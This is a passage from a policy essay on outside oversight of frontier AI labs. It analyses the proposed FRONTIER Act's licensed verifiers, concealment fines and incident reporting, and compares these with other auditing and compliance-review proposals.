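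The FRONTIER Act could make concealment much more expensive, because it would count each day of a continuing violation as a separate violation, with a fine of up to $1 million. In the third situation, fines for concealment would have to reach about $67 million to make disclosure the cheaper choice. A lab that hid a reportable incident for 68 days could be fined that much.

However, the daily fines would also apply to breaches the lab had not noticed. Anthropic found a gap in its filters that had lasted eleven months. If a court treated a similar gap as a breach of the lab's framework, the maximum fine would be about $330 million. The bill's penalty clauses include no reduction for labs that report their own breaches. A better rule would count days from when the lab learned of the breach and sharply reduce the fine for labs that reported it promptly.

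The inequality applies only to flaws that a lab has found, so a lab can avoid the choice by not looking. *Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier et al., 2025) cites research that found "strategic overlooking" of uncomfortable knowledge beneath formal compliance in Japan's nuclear industry before the Fukushima disaster. Only independent testing by outsiders, or rules that require a lab to run specific tests, can make ignorance less attractive.

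### What the FRONTIER Act would change

The FRONTIER Act is the most detailed American proposal for outside judgment of AI labs. It comes from a broader draft called the Great American AI Act, according to *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House* (Baeza Garcia, 2026). Labs with more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in spending on AI development over three years would have to publish a safety framework, follow it, and hire an auditor every year to check their compliance.

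Labs with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in such spending would also need a licensed verifier. According to the newsletter Policy Gradients, the auditor certifies that a lab has followed its framework, while the verifier judges whether the framework is adequate. A lab could not satisfy the verifier just by making modest promises and keeping them, so the second check addresses a major weakness of SB 53.

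The verifier would have access to unredacted records and would report at least every six months. Each report would go to the lab and the government at the same time, so the lab could not hold back an unwelcome one. The government could order another assessment to "reproduce or validate" the findings. This resembles Gujarat's repeat measurements, but the bill does not require these checks to be routine or random.

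The lab would choose and pay both the auditor and the verifier. The bill forbids labs to make an auditor's pay depend on the audit's results and requires verifiers to show that they are independent of the industry. These rules would stop the crudest conflicts of interest, but a verifier could still be lenient in the hope of being hired again. It would also have a reason to report every weakness it found, because it could lose its licence if a model it had approved turned out to be inadequately protected, unless it had warned of the problem and the lab had failed to act.

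The standard verifiers would apply also leaves much to opinion. A model's safeguards would be acceptable if its expected benefits outweighed its catastrophic risk, given the likelihood and size of each. Teachers and banks made more generous judgments when they had more discretion. Verifiers would also be immune from lawsuits over catastrophes unless someone proved wilful misconduct, so a careless verifier would mainly risk losing its licence. Without that immunity, though, perhaps few organisations would accept the work.

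Congress could bring the bill closer to the Gujarat system by having the government assign verifiers at random and pay them from a fund. The bill already lets the government charge large labs a fee to cover the cost of registering them, so a similar fee could pay for verification.

The bill mixes judgment with improvement. Verifiers would recommend corrections, decide whether the lab's response was good enough, and refer violations to prosecutors. General Electric's managers had a similar double role as counsellors and judges. A lab engineer who asked a verifier for advice about an unfixed weakness would be telling someone who could refer the lab to prosecutors. Verifiers who had recommended a correction would also later judge their own advice.

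The bill's incident reports are confidential but not protected. The federal government would have to limit access to them, but state attorneys general could ask to receive them and could sue labs that had broken the bill's reporting rules or their own frameworks. A lab would therefore regard such a report as summative, meaning that it is used to judge the lab, even though the public doesn't see it.

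The bill's supporters consider outside judgment the more urgent need. Freedman and Hadfield argue that the public learned of the July incidents only because OpenAI and Anthropic chose to disclose them. Their argument is more convincing for Anthropic, which had found old intrusions in its own records, than for OpenAI, whose victim already knew. Freedman and Hadfield also expect licensed verifiers to help insurers, who currently have no trusted outside assessment to use when pricing coverage for an AI catastrophe. Freedman runs Fathom, the nonprofit that developed and promotes this model of verification, though it takes no money from corporations.

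In *The accounting lesson Congress still hasn't applied to AI*, Germer (2026), writing from the accounting profession, calls the bill a meaningful step but argues that oversight begins too late without truly independent verification and records made at the time of the events. Such records would strengthen both channels, because staff could write candidly about a failure afterwards while auditors relied on logs that nobody had been able to revise in hindsight.

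### Other proposals, and where they stand

Homewood and colleagues (2025), in *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks*, examine a more modest kind of outside judgment, in which a reviewer checks only whether a lab follows its own safety framework. They expect such reviews to improve compliance and reassure people inside and outside the company, but also to cost money, create security risks and possibly damage the lab's reputation. Labs can start these reviews before a law requires them, and Anthropic already commissions a check of its main procedures about once a year.

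*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage et al., 2026) proposes that outsiders with secure access to confidential information verify labs' claims and compare their practices with relevant standards. It defines four levels of assurance, ranging from a time-limited audit of particular systems to continuous verification designed to withstand deception by the company. These levels would show readers how much an audit could have missed. For example, METR's access differed considerably between its reviews of Anthropic's risk reports, but a headline saying that METR agreed with Anthropic would not reveal this.

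*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), prepared at Governor Newsom's request, recommended outside evaluation, protection for whistleblowers, and a system for reporting harmful events after release. It also recommended safe harbours to reduce the legal risk for outside researchers who test a model without the lab's permission. California adopted whistleblower protection and incident reporting in SB 53, but not compulsory outside evaluation.

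| Proposal | Main purpose | Who would choose the outsider | Status in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act's licensed verifiers | Judging whether safeguards are adequate | The lab, from licensed organisations | Bill before the House |
| Third-party compliance reviews | Judging whether a lab follows its framework | Usually the lab | Voluntary at Anthropic; yearly under the FRONTIER Act if it passes |
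| Frontier AI auditing | Judging claims and practices, with advice as a by-product | Still open | Proposal, with METR's reviews as partial precedents |
| Confidential incident reporting | Warning governments; learning is secondary | Nobody, since labs report on themselves | Law in California; due in New York in 2027; included in the FRONTIER Act |
| Reciprocal reporting among labs, as Kolt and colleagues propose | Improvement, and informing regulators | Nobody, since labs report on themselves | Proposal |

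None of the laws or bills in the table would give labs the kind of protection pilots have. Legislators have understandably concentrated on judgment after the attacks of 2026, but they have tended to treat confidentiality as if it were enough to produce candour.

The FRONTIER Act had made little visible progress by the autumn. Six representatives from both parties sponsored it, and the House referred it to two committees on 23 July, according to LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026). *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reported in mid-September that none of the AI bills committees approved over the summer had reached the House floor.

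If Congress passes the bill, it would also limit experiments by states. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) says that states could no longer impose new duties on AI developers for catastrophic-risk transparency, outside auditing or incident reporting, and names the laws of California, New York and Illinois as targets. A state that wanted to assign auditors at random, or to give labs a protected channel in return for mandatory reports, would probably have to persuade Congress first.
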